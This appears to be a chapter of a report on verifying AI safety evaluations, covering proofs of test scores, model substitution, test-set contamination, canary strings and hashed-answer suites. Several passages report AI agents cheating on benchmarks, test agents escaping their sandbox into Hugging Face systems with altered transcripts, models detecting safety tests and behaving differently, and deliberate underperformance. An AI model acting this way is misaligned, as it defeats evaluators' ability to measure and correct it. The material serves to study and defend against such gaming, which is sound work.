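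*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves that ordinary floating-point results lie within a permitted rounding error, checking a random sample of the computation instead of all of it. At the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and might not be caught. That setting is reasonable for the system's intended purpose of detecting providers that save money by running a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for safety, since changing a few words can turn a refusal into an answer. Lowering the limit to 10% of tokens raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

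### Checking a score from a few items

In an interactive proof, a checker who can ask questions doesn't need a proof for every item. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who pays a seller to collect data and train a model, and has only the seller's word that the result is good.

In the September 2026 proposal discussed earlier, which has not been implemented, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris apply this idea to auditing with reusable sets of items. General bounds on random sampling show what any such check can achieve.

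Suppose the developer commits to a list of 1,000 verdicts and claims 29 failures when there are really 50. At least 21 verdicts must be false. The checker then draws t items at random and demands a proof for each. If a share e of the verdicts is false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

(1 − e)^t

If 21 of the 1,000 verdicts are false (e = 0.021), a sample of 142 catches the lie at least 95% of the time, so the developer writes 142 proofs instead of 1,000. Fewer false verdicts would be harder to catch, but the model in the example needs at least 21 to pass.

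That checks a claim about a fixed list. A reusable audit set has a different purpose, which is to estimate how often any of several models would fail on a much larger bank of prompts. Suppose N models already exist when a beacon selects m prompts from the bank. The chance that the sample understates any model's true failure rate by ε or more is at most

N × e^(−2mε²)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. To keep that chance below δ, the set needs m = ln(N/δ) / (2ε²) prompts. With ε = 2 points and δ = 5%, one model needs 3,745 prompts and 1,000 models need 12,380. Reuse is cheap because the number of models enters only through its logarithm, but, as with any public sample, it works only for models that existed before the draw.

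Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied the single-model version in ZKAudit. To estimate where a film ranked in a recommender's list, they used 600 samples for a margin of 5 points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point, as the formula requires. The proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points, so the bound is conservative.

### A favourable suite gives a valid proof

A proof covers only the committed items, so a developer can drop the failures before committing, as with NoCherry. If 950 prompts remain, a proof of a 0% failure rate on them would be valid. South and colleagues say that such a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. They add that a developer could train a model to do well on one particular suite, serve that same model and pass every later check.

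Proofs take a lot of computation, but that doesn't discourage developers from reporting only their best result. South and colleagues recommend running the model first and writing the proof later, because an ordinary run takes little computation. A developer could therefore try 20 suites or 27 models in the ordinary way and prove only the best result.

If the model picks its words partly by chance, the developer could also run the suite under many seeds and prove only the run with the best score. FlashProve prevents this in its strictest mode by accepting only the most likely token at each step. Sable instead derives the seed from a value the client supplies.

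The developer could also cut off a harmful answer after a harmless opening sentence. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that a shortened reply can pass as complete in a FlashProve proof. Sable's proof includes the rule for when the model stops writing. With FlashProve, the evaluator would have to require every reply to end with the model's own stop marker.

*AudiFair*, a system for auditing whether models treat groups of people fairly, uses zero-knowledge proofs and a coin toss between the two sides to stop the developer from choosing the test data. In a typical coin-toss protocol, each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and software adds them to get the seed. Neither side can control the sum if the other chose honestly. However, the side that reveals second can calculate the result before revealing its own number and refuse to continue, so the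 rules should count a refusal as a failed audit.

To rule out a favourable choice in the running example, someone other than the developer would have to choose the prompts and publish T before the run.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

South and colleagues compare a developer that tests one model and sells another to Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. To prevent such a switch, they use the hash of the weights a second time. A customer who receives an answer can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produce that answer to the customer's question.

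Customers can challenge a random sample of answers instead of every one. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for 10% of requests. If a customer challenges 30 past answers at random, there is about a 96% chance that at least one came from the other model. Challenging that answer exposes the substitution unless the tested model would have given the same answer.

A successful challenge shows that the developer has a model with that hash that can produce the answer, but not which computer or model produced it at the time. This hardly matters for a safety claim, since the customer got an answer that the tested model would have given. A challenge can also fail even when the developer is honest, if the developer serves an ordinary floating-point model but runs the proof on a whole-number one.

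Proofs of which version of a model is running may arrive before proofs of complete test scores. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes them as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because they also help developers detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has not announced any plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services, according to Ticong.

But the weights are only part of what a customer uses. Suppose the model alone gives harmful answers to 50 of the 1,000 prompts, and a separate filter blocks 30 of those answers. The developer tests the model with the filter on and reports a 2% failure rate. If it later turns the filter off to reduce complaints, the failure rate rises to 5%, but the hash of the weights stays the same. The table lists what else can change.

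| What changes after the test | Does the hash of the weights change? | What the developer would also have to commit to |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (hidden instructions before the user's question) | No | The text of the instructions |
| Filter on questions or answers | No | The filter's own weights and its threshold |
| Tools, such as web search | No | The list of tools and a record of what each returned |
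| Sampling rule or reasoning limit | No | The settings |
| Compressed copy of the weights | Yes, if the hash covers the copy in use | The compressed weights |

The system prompt is the easiest to include, because it is part of the model's input. The developer can publish its hash before the test and prove that the input for every answer, in the test and afterwards, began with the same text. Song's design commits to the hidden instructions, the sampling rule and the number format together with the weights.

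A filter is often another AI model, so it needs its own hash and its own proofs. Song excludes outside filters from his first version and suggests giving each a separate commitment. Excluding the filter can make a safe service look unsafe, because the proof would show the unfiltered model's harmful answer, which the customer never received.

Tools are the hardest case, because a proof can show that the model received a certain web page from a search tool but not that the page was real, complete or the same as it would have been during the test. Song's system does not try to prove that tool results are true. An evaluator can make the score reproducible by giving the model the same recorded pages every time, but customers will use the model on live pages that were never in the suite.

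## When test items reach the model

A valid proof shows that a model earned a certain score on a fixed suite, but it doesn't show whether the model had seen the items before.

### How items leak

Many items leak because someone publishes them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy a new suite into other code repositories, forums and datasets. A developer who excludes only the original file will miss the copies. Suites behind a login can enter the training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one.

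A test suite and a training set may also draw on the same sources. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on a dataset for teaching models to refuse requests in a psychologically informed way, tested its models on SORRY-Bench, a refusal suite with 440 basic prompts. It found 37 of those prompts in its own training data, because both collections drew on public safety datasets. It dropped the 37 prompts and all their variants from the test.

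Secret items can leak on the day of the test if the evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary interface. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that questions people send to one model can end up in the training data of later models.

Test items can also influence a model through people who have seen them. Someone who helped write a secret suite could take a job with a developer, or a contractor could write test prompts for one client and training prompts for another. Neither would have to copy a file, because remembering that the suite has forty questions about picking locks is enough to steer a model's training. No search of the training data would reveal the leak.

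Finally, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) may find the answers while taking the test.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by which precaution fails to stop them. Keeping a test suite private stops only direct leaks, where the items get into the training data, either word for word or paraphrased. It doesn't help if the training data include the documents the items came from, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict, or so many similar items that the model can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers during the run.

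Whether prior exposure spoils a result depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a secret question about a dangerous pathogen comes from a published paper that was in the model's training data. The result is misleading if the question tests whether the model can work out the answer, but correct if it tests whether the model has the information, because the model would give a user the same answer.

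Few reports describe their precautions against leaked test items in enough detail for readers to judge them. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. About 5% fully described their precautions against direct leaks, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. These percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed. Their median agreement score was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

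A test suite can also shape a model without any of its text entering the training data. A team that checks the model's safety score after every training run will tend to keep the changes that raise it. The report on the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore separates the safety suites its developers used during training, such as HarmBench, from four they held out, including WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The held-out results deserve more weight.

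### Which way the error goes

In a refusal test, a leak usually makes the model look safer than it is. The developer can train the model to refuse the leaked prompts, deliberately or by accident, without making it refuse similar requests.

The model in the running example fails 50 of the 1,000 test prompts and must fail 21 fewer to pass. If someone leaks prompts at random and training fixes every leaked failure, about 420 prompts would have to leak. A developer that had logged the whole test and knew which prompts its model failed would need to fix only 21. In both cases the measured failure rate would be 2.9%, but the model would still fail about 5% of comparable customer requests.

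In a test of dangerous capabilities, a leak usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model can answer 300 of 1,000 questions about making weapons, and then 200 of the questions leak with their answers. It will now get those 200 right and about 240 of the other 800, so its score rises from 30% to 44% although it is hardly more useful to a weapon maker.

That is the safer mistake, but it could still delay a harmless model. Once people know that a suite has leaked, a developer can also dismiss a real rise in dangerous knowledge as memorisation.

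A model can also do worse on a capability test if it or its developer recognises the questions. A developer that has the questions could train the model to get those specific ones wrong. Even without that training, a model might hold back if it recognises a test and gains something by appearing weak. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. If a model scored 20% or less on 1,000 questions, evaluators should be suspicious, because guessing would produce such a low score fewer than two times in 10,000. But a model that held back more carefully and scored 25% would look like one that knows nothing.

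| What happened | Refusal suite | Dangerous-capability suite |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the items with good answers | Looks too safe | Looks too capable |
| The model trained on the items with bad answers | Looks too unsafe | Looks too incapable |
| The agent found the answers during the run | Rarely applies | Looks too capable |
| The model or developer recognised the test and adapted | Looks too safe | Looks too incapable |

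The case in the second row can happen by accident in refusal tests. Chat logs contain replies as well as prompts, so if an older model complied with a harmful request, training on that conversation could teach a new model to do the same.

### Measured overlap with safety suites

The clearest measurements come from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly trained models from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, the team compared its test suites with public training datasets. It counted a test prompt and a training prompt as overlapping if the runs of eight consecutive tokens they shared covered more than half of the test prompt.

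This table gives the share of each safety suite that overlapped with each dataset. A dash means the team listed no overlap above 5%.

| Training dataset | HarmBench | Do-Anything-Now | JailbreakTrigger | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSys Chat 1M (chat logs) | 9.4% | 90.3% | 75.0% | – |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part (chat logs) | – | 54.0% | 9.0% | – |
| WildGuardMix (safety training) | – | 39.7% | 19.0% | – |
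| WildJailbreak (safety training) | 6.3% | – | – | 8.2% |

Do-Anything-Now consists of jailbreaks (prompts that try to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules) that researchers collected from real use. Many people had presumably pasted the same texts into chatbots, so the very high overlap doesn't show that the suite leaked into the logs. Jailbreaks also tend to be long and reusable, so two prompts could share most of their text but ask for quite different things at the end.

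The HarmBench figures are lower but easier to relate to a test result. WildJailbreak is meant to teach models to handle harmful requests, so a model trained on it would have practised on about 6% of HarmBench. That could lower its failure rate by up to 6.3 percentage points, if it would otherwise have failed every one of those prompts. A model that has to get from 5% to below 3% would need only a third of that reduction.

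The Tulu team measured the overlap in prompts but not its effect on safety scores. It deleted the matching entries from the datasets it used and released the cleaned versions so other developers can avoid the same leaks. The cleaning removed 5.4% of the WildChat data but only 0.7% of WildJailbreak. The team didn't train on LMSys Chat 1M.

Comparable figures are hard to find for WMDP and AdvBench, another widely used set of harmful requests. Both are public, so they have probably been copied.

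### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented leak involves the coding suite SWE-bench Verified, whose 23 missing tasks came up earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported two investigations, one into faulty tasks and one into leaks.

For the first, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

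- In 49 tasks, the automated tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix and rejected other correct ones. One required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The remaining 7 had other problems.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the suite "Flawed".

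The faults helped to expose the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, which involved the software Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. It had evidently learned about the later change during training.

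OpenAI then looked for leaks in three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the correct fix and the tests for each task, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. A judge model rated how much each response revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

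All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix when given a fragment of a task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the original code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of the description and the fix.

This is strong evidence that the models were trained on material from those tasks. It doesn't show how many tasks leaked, because OpenAI published examples but no rate. It also doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the suite itself. The tasks come from public software projects, so a model could have learned a fix from a project's history without being trained on SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the suite secret might therefore have made little difference.

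OpenAI reports that models previously exposed to a task were more likely to solve it, because they had information needed to pass the faulty tests. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the suite, stopped publishing its own scores and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder leaks and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. It withdrew the recommendation after its later audit found many broken tasks there too, but it did not cite new evidence of leaks.

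### Detecting a leak from the order of the items

OpenAI had to ask each model about individual tasks and judge the answers. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical test that works on a whole file without access to the training data or weights.

A language model assigns a probability to any text by estimating how likely each token is after the ones before it. If the items in a suite are in random order, a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to assign a high probability to that order than to any other. A model that has memorised part of the file will tend to rate item 2 as more likely after item 1, which raises the probability it assigns to the published order.

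In the basic version, the tester joins the items into one long text and records the probability the model gives it. The tester then shuffles the items m times and counts how many shuffled versions, k, the model finds likelier than the published one. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more likely than the published order, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If 30 are more likely, p is 0.31, which is no evidence of a leak. The method needs a reasonably long list. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so the published one would rank first by chance about 4% of the time.

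Very small p-values would take a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to divide the file into groups of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each group. For every group they calculate

s = log probability in the published order − average log probability over the shuffles

They then use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero. Suppose five groups give differences of 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The average is 0.6 and its standard error is about 0.26, so t is about 2.3 and p is about 0.04, which would be mild evidence of a leak. A real test would use more groups, and 10 to 20 worked best in the researchers' experiments.

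To test the method, they trained a small model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text into which they had inserted ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, with p-values of 0.00000000002 or less in the group version, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four.

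They also checked four open models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, against eight public test suites and found little sign of leaks. They analysed MMLU, a collection of exam questions, separately and found hints of a mild leak in both of those models. Across the other 28 comparisons, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Chance alone would produce a value that low about 3% of the time in that many comparisons, so they treated this result cautiously.

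All four models are old, and finding no leak can't rule out that a model trained on a single copy of the items. The method also works only if the model learned the items in the published order. It would miss prompts that entered the training data one by one through chat logs, and a dishonest developer could shuffle the file before training on it. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) later confirmed that deliberate leaks are hard to find, raising scores on public suites by up to 15% with a training technique that avoided detection.

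Oren and colleagues ask suite owners to shuffle their items at random before publishing them and to announce that they did so. Otherwise a model might assign a higher probability to the original order even if it never trained on the test, for example because the owner numbered the items or placed similar ones together. An order drawn with a beacon would count as a random shuffle. Committing to the order before testing also protects developers from false accusations, because an accuser who could choose the "original" order afterwards could try many until one happened to get a high probability.

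To use this method on a secret suite, the owner would have to give the model the entire file in its original order. Checking for a leak through the developer's interface could therefore expose the suite, but the owner could run the check in an enclave instead. The interface also has to report the probabilities of text that the user supplies, which many commercial services don't do.

### Why paraphrases escape

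The order test and the Tulu team's search both look for exact wording, which is a particular weakness for safety suites because their prompts are so short. The first item in the four-item suite, "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?", has eleven words. If a training example replaced "neighbour's" with "friend's", the longest run of words the two prompts shared would be five, and a search for runs of eight would find nothing. Comparing hashes would help even less, because changing a single character changes the hash.

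Training on paraphrased test items can still raise a model's score substantially. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model with 13 billion parameters on rephrased test items. Filters that check for shared runs of words did not catch the items, and the model scored about as well as GPT-4, which was far more capable.

A search could compare meanings instead of words. The Tulu team tried this, using software that places texts with similar meanings close together, but couldn't tell paraphrases from prompts on the same topic. With refusal prompts, the distinction isn't clear even in principle. A developer should train its model to refuse burglars, and some of the training prompts will inevitably resemble the test prompts. The model also needs to refuse burglars who word their requests differently from those in training.

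To check whether a score depends on the exact items used, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing, before scoring, a set of changes that leave the point of each item intact, such as new names or numbers. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and changed items, with margins of error. If the model failed 2% of the original 1,000 prompts and 6% of the reworded ones, its training had probably fitted the original wording too closely. The gap wouldn't prove a leak, because some models are sensitive to wording. But it would show that 2% understated the model's failure rate, which matters more for a safety decision than why the model did better on the original prompts.

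### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a suite owner puts in every copy of the items. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on a file that included it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the standard example, BIG-bench, a large public suite with a long random identifier in each task.

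The first use depends entirely on the developer. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canaries don't stop a developer who wants the test items in the training data. Such a developer can delete the string and keep the items. People who copy a few prompts into a forum post will usually leave out the string too. OpenAI's audit recommends filtering strictly by canary string and putting passwords on published test files.

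The second use needs a rule for deciding what counts as a match. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has a canary of 28 characters. Its software first searches a model's output for the exact string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for near matches, scoring each candidate by

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer string)

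One wrong character out of 28 gives a similarity of 0.96. But only the last six characters of this canary are random, and the rest spells out the suite's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed the format but got all six random characters wrong would still score 0.79, so the threshold for a match has to be well above that. A long random string would avoid the problem.

The suite also uses the same canary in its public repository and its secret items. A model that reproduces the canary has most likely read the public repository, which doesn't show whether the secret items leaked. The suite's designers argue that the canary would reveal a leak if the model's developer had never had access to the repository, but that is hard to establish when the repository is public. It would be simpler to use a different canary for the secret items.

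Canary strings do little to keep logged prompts out of training data. The evaluator normally sends only the prompt, so the developer's log won't contain the canary and a filter won't remove the entry. Adding the canary to each prompt would fix that, but it would also show the model that it was being tested.

The 31 nearly impossible coding tasks suggest another kind of tripwire. A suite owner could add 20 multiple-choice questions with no right answer to a capability test, and randomly mark one of the four options for each as correct. A model that hadn't seen the answer key would match it on about five of them. If a model matched it on 15 or more, the key had almost certainly leaked, since guessing would produce a score that high only about four times in a million. The owner would have to record in the commitment which questions were fake, so that everyone could leave them out of the score.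 This would catch a leaked answer key even if someone had removed every canary.

### Agents that look for the answers

An agent can find an answer during the test instead of remembering it. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three cases. The answer may be in the test environment, for instance in a coding project's saved history, which contains the later fix. It may be on the open web. Or the agent may defeat the environment's isolation and break out to get it. Evaluators can deal with the first case by cleaning the environment, the second by cutting off the internet, and both by reading the record of what the agent did.

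Some models take such shortcuts far more often than others. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure how often agents cheat, for example by using a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek both reached 75%, and Grok 78%. These rates cover several kinds of shortcut on one benchmark, so they don't show how often the models would look up answers in a safety test. But the differences are large enough to distort a comparison between two models if only one of them cheats.

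Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Don't look up answers online" can sometimes work well. Evaluators should give such instructions, but Angulo and colleagues are right not to count them as a safeguard, because a test result shouldn't depend on whether the tested model obeys them.

Agents may also seek information about the scoring more than the answers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the agents had reached an answer key. In August, METR published an investigation concluding that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safety settings for the test, and Angulo and colleagues caution that one incident can't show how common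 such behaviour is.

Hiding the answers better won't stop an agent from working out what the scorer rewards. A commitment to the scoring rule doesn't help either, because an agent that discovers the rule can still aim for a high score without doing the task. In a safety test, it could learn which actions count as harmful and avoid only those. The scorer should therefore run on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

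The record of the run should also be protected from tampering. METR's investigators found that transcripts from the July incident had been altered, so evaluators can't rely on an agent's own records to show that it stayed inside its environment. Evaluators could send a hash of each log entry to another machine as the test runs. This would let them detect later changes, but an agent that controlled the logging software could still write false entries.

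### Models that recognise a test they have never seen

A model may also notice that it is being tested even when no items have leaked, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A thousand blunt, one-line requests for help with crimes don't look much like ordinary use, and a staged scenario in which an agent happens to find a password may seem too convenient.

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a study by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore. The study found that several leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could detect when they were undergoing a safety evaluation and changed their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real requests for tests. A model that labels 60% of tests as tests might also label 50% of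 real requests that way, which would mean that it labels many requests of either kind as tests and can barely distinguish between them.

If a model can tell tests from real requests, the effect on its safety score can be large. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 10% of the dangerous requests it believes are real, but to only 1% of those it takes for a test. If it recognises 60% of the prompts in a suite as tests, its measured failure rate will be 4.6%. If it recognises 78%, the rate falls just below 3%, which would pass a 3% limit, but customers who make the same requests will still get harmful answers 10% of the time.

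Developers can recognise tests too, for example by an evaluator's account name or a sudden run of a thousand dangerous prompts. They could then switch on a stricter filter until the test is over. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and spreading the dangerous prompts among harmless requests.

Hiding a test from the model takes more work, because the items have to look like real requests. An evaluator could check this before committing to a suite by mixing its prompts with genuine user requests and asking other models to pick out the test prompts. If those models did much better than chance, the evaluator could rewrite the most obvious prompts. It would be better not to use the model under test, since that would show it the prompts in advance.

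## Keeping a fixed suite usable after items are exposed

A commitment stops a suite owner from changing items unnoticed, but the owner has a good reason to change an item that has leaked. If the item stays, it inflates the score of any model that was trained to refuse it. If the owner replaces it, the new item won't match the published hash, and outsiders have to work out whether the owner did this to repair the suite or to remove an item that a model had failed.

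Audits make this harder, because any item the owner reveals to prove that the suite is sound is public from then on. Suppose each audit reveals a random 10% of the 1,000 prompts, drawn from the full list every time. A prompt has a 90% chance of staying secret in any one audit, so after a audits the exposed share is

1 − 0.9^a

That comes to 27% of the suite after three audits, 52% after seven and 90% after 22. The seventh audit would reveal only about 53 prompts that were still secret, because earlier audits had already published the others in its sample. If each draw skipped published prompts, ten audits would publish the whole suite.

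Testing exposes prompts much faster than auditing does. A single run through a developer's ordinary interface gives that developer all 1,000.

The owner can at least avoid using up prompts separately for audits and for replacement by combining the two. The owner publishes the 100 prompts that the beacon selects, retires them and adds 100 from a reserve. The suite stays at 1,000 secret prompts, each prompt lasts ten audits on average, and seven audits use 700 reserve prompts.

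### AILuminate's practice, official and reserve prompts

MLCommons planned for prompts to be replaced when it built AILuminate, the safety suite whose reserve prompts went into the Gemini enclave pilot. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set for version 1.0, each with 12,000 English prompts. Both are random samples from one pool, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Developers can use the practice set to find problems. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for the published grades. It can rotate reserve prompts into the official set and watch for signs that models have fitted the older prompts too closely. The paper doesn't give the size of this reserve.

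MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for people who run the suite, lists four versions of the test:

| Test | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Grader | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Public | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | MLCommons' private grader | No |
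| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

Separate practice and official sets are a good defence against lucky scores. A developer with 27 candidate models can run them all on the practice prompts and submit the best, but if that model came first only by luck, it won't have the same advantage on the 12,000 different prompts in the official set.

The two accounts disagree about where the 1,200 public prompts come from. Ghosh and colleagues say they are a tenth of the practice set, while the guide describes them as a random sample of the official test. If the guide were right, a tenth of the hidden prompts would be on the internet. The guide is probably just loosely worded, but a published commitment to each set would let anyone check.

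The rules against training on the prompts are fairly light. An appendix to the paper lists about fifty ways the suite could fail, with the precautions that MLCommons did and didn't adopt. A licence forbids training on the sample prompts, but MLCommons didn't make developers sign an agreement not to do so. This is evidently the licence on the full practice set, since the 1,200 public prompts carry a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit. Contracts forbid the companies that wrote the prompts from licensing them to anyone else.

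A further rule discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, such as tuning the model to refuse the listed hazard topics selectively. Yet MLCommons offers the offline practice test for "iterative in-house alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting and testing a model. A model tuned this way will probably score better on the official prompts too, because they come from the same pool as the practice prompts. It may have become safer in general, or only on prompts written in the style of AILuminate's suppliers. Comparing the practice and official scores can't show which happened, because both would rise in either case.

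To detect leaks, MLCommons adds new prompts from time to time and compares the scores on new and old ones. It chose not to search the internet for copies of its prompts, and it didn't add canaries. A leak would therefore show up only after MLCommons had added enough new prompts to reveal a gap in scores.

When a new version comes out, anyone who publishes an older result must label it "obsolete" and say that nobody should use it for safety decisions. Developers must also keep an advertised model's system prompt, weights and safety features the same as those of the model MLCommons tested. A developer who breaks the rules, even by accident, can face a permanent ban.

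The grading method also makes it easier to replace exposed prompts. AILuminate divides a model's rate of bad answers by that of a reference, which is the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good". If a model's rate is 5% and the reference's is 4%, the ratio is 1.25, and harder replacement prompts that doubled both rates would leave the grade unchanged. This works less well if the reference models were trained on the old prompts, and it doesn't apply to the top grade, "Excellent", which requires a rate of 0.1% or less regardless of the reference's rate.

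Outsiders can read the public prompts, run them on any model and judge whether they are sensible. But they can't confirm that the official prompts are similar, or that two models with grades from the same version faced the same prompts, because MLCommons may have rotated in some reserve prompts between the two tests. Ghosh and colleagues left the results out of their paper because the online results may change when problems are found. Corrections are welcome, but readers need a dated record of them. If MLCommons published a hash of the prompt set beside every grade, readers could tell when the set had changed without seeing the prompts.

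The "confidential" official prompts are also not fully secret. The official test requires a model that MLCommons can reach through a hosting service or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and a developer that runs its own API receives all 12,000 prompts.

### Publishing the questions and hashing the answers

An owner doesn't have to guard the questions at all if only the answers are dangerous. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a suite for topics such as bioterrorism in which the questions are public and the correct answers appear only as hashes. Websites store passwords in much the same way. The procedure has four steps:

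1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with its question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can, and hash those answers in the same way.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and those where the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

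Anyone can test a model by asking it the questions, hashing its answers and counting the matches. The auditor never needs to see an answer in plain text.

This works well for a fixed suite because nobody can change a public question or its hash unnoticed, and outsiders with access to the model can check a score. But the experts' agreement is the only evidence that the answers are right, and experts can agree on a wrong answer.

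The main weakness is that attackers can guess answers. The salt is the question itself, which is public, so it forces an attacker to start again for each question but doesn't hide the answer as a secret salt would. Bricman therefore recommends Argon2id, a deliberately slow hash function, with settings that he estimates would take about a minute per hash on one processor core. An evaluator could check 1,000 answers in about 17 hours on one core, or much faster on several.

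At that speed, an attacker would need at most two minutes to crack a yes-or-no question. If the answer were one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all would take a week on one core but less than three hours on 64 cores. An attacker could save time by asking a language model for its 100 most likely answers and hashing those first.

Bricman concedes that his protocol can only slow down this last attack. He argues that if a model can produce the answer in a hundred attempts, it already had some of the knowledge. That is partly true, but the model didn't know which of its hundred answers was correct, and the published hash reveals it. Once an attacker has posted a cracked answer, the owner can retire the question but can't make the answer secret again.

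The answers must also be short and exact, because even a small change in wording produces a different hash. If the stored answer is "ethanol", a model that answers "ethyl alcohol" is marked wrong. Bricman suggests asking for a molecule's SMILES code, which writes its structure as a line of text. But ethanol can be CCO or OCC in SMILES, so the suite would also need a rule for choosing one standard form, much as PRML does for its manifests. Hashed answers can't be used to score tasks that take many steps, or refusal tests, since there are countless acceptable ways to decline a request.

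Bricman also warns that his protocol can't make a model answer honestly, and public questions make it easier for a developer to train a model to fail on purpose. One advantage of the protocol over a partial-credit test is that it gives little guidance to someone trying to train a model in dangerous knowledge, because each answer is simply right or wrong and slow to check.

Bricman's paper supports the design with arguments about possible attacks, which is weaker evidence than a trial with real experts would be. AILuminate instead keeps its official questions secret, as does Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities.

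### Gray Swan's promise to publish every result

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The company says its researchers write the benchmarks, test each new release on them and publish every result. It keeps the items private so they stay out of training data.

The number of results differs widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and its GPT-6.2 Sol has nine, though both reports are dated 17 November. Gemini 4 Neon has eight. The chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models, and the reward hacking benchmark, which measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, covers 20.

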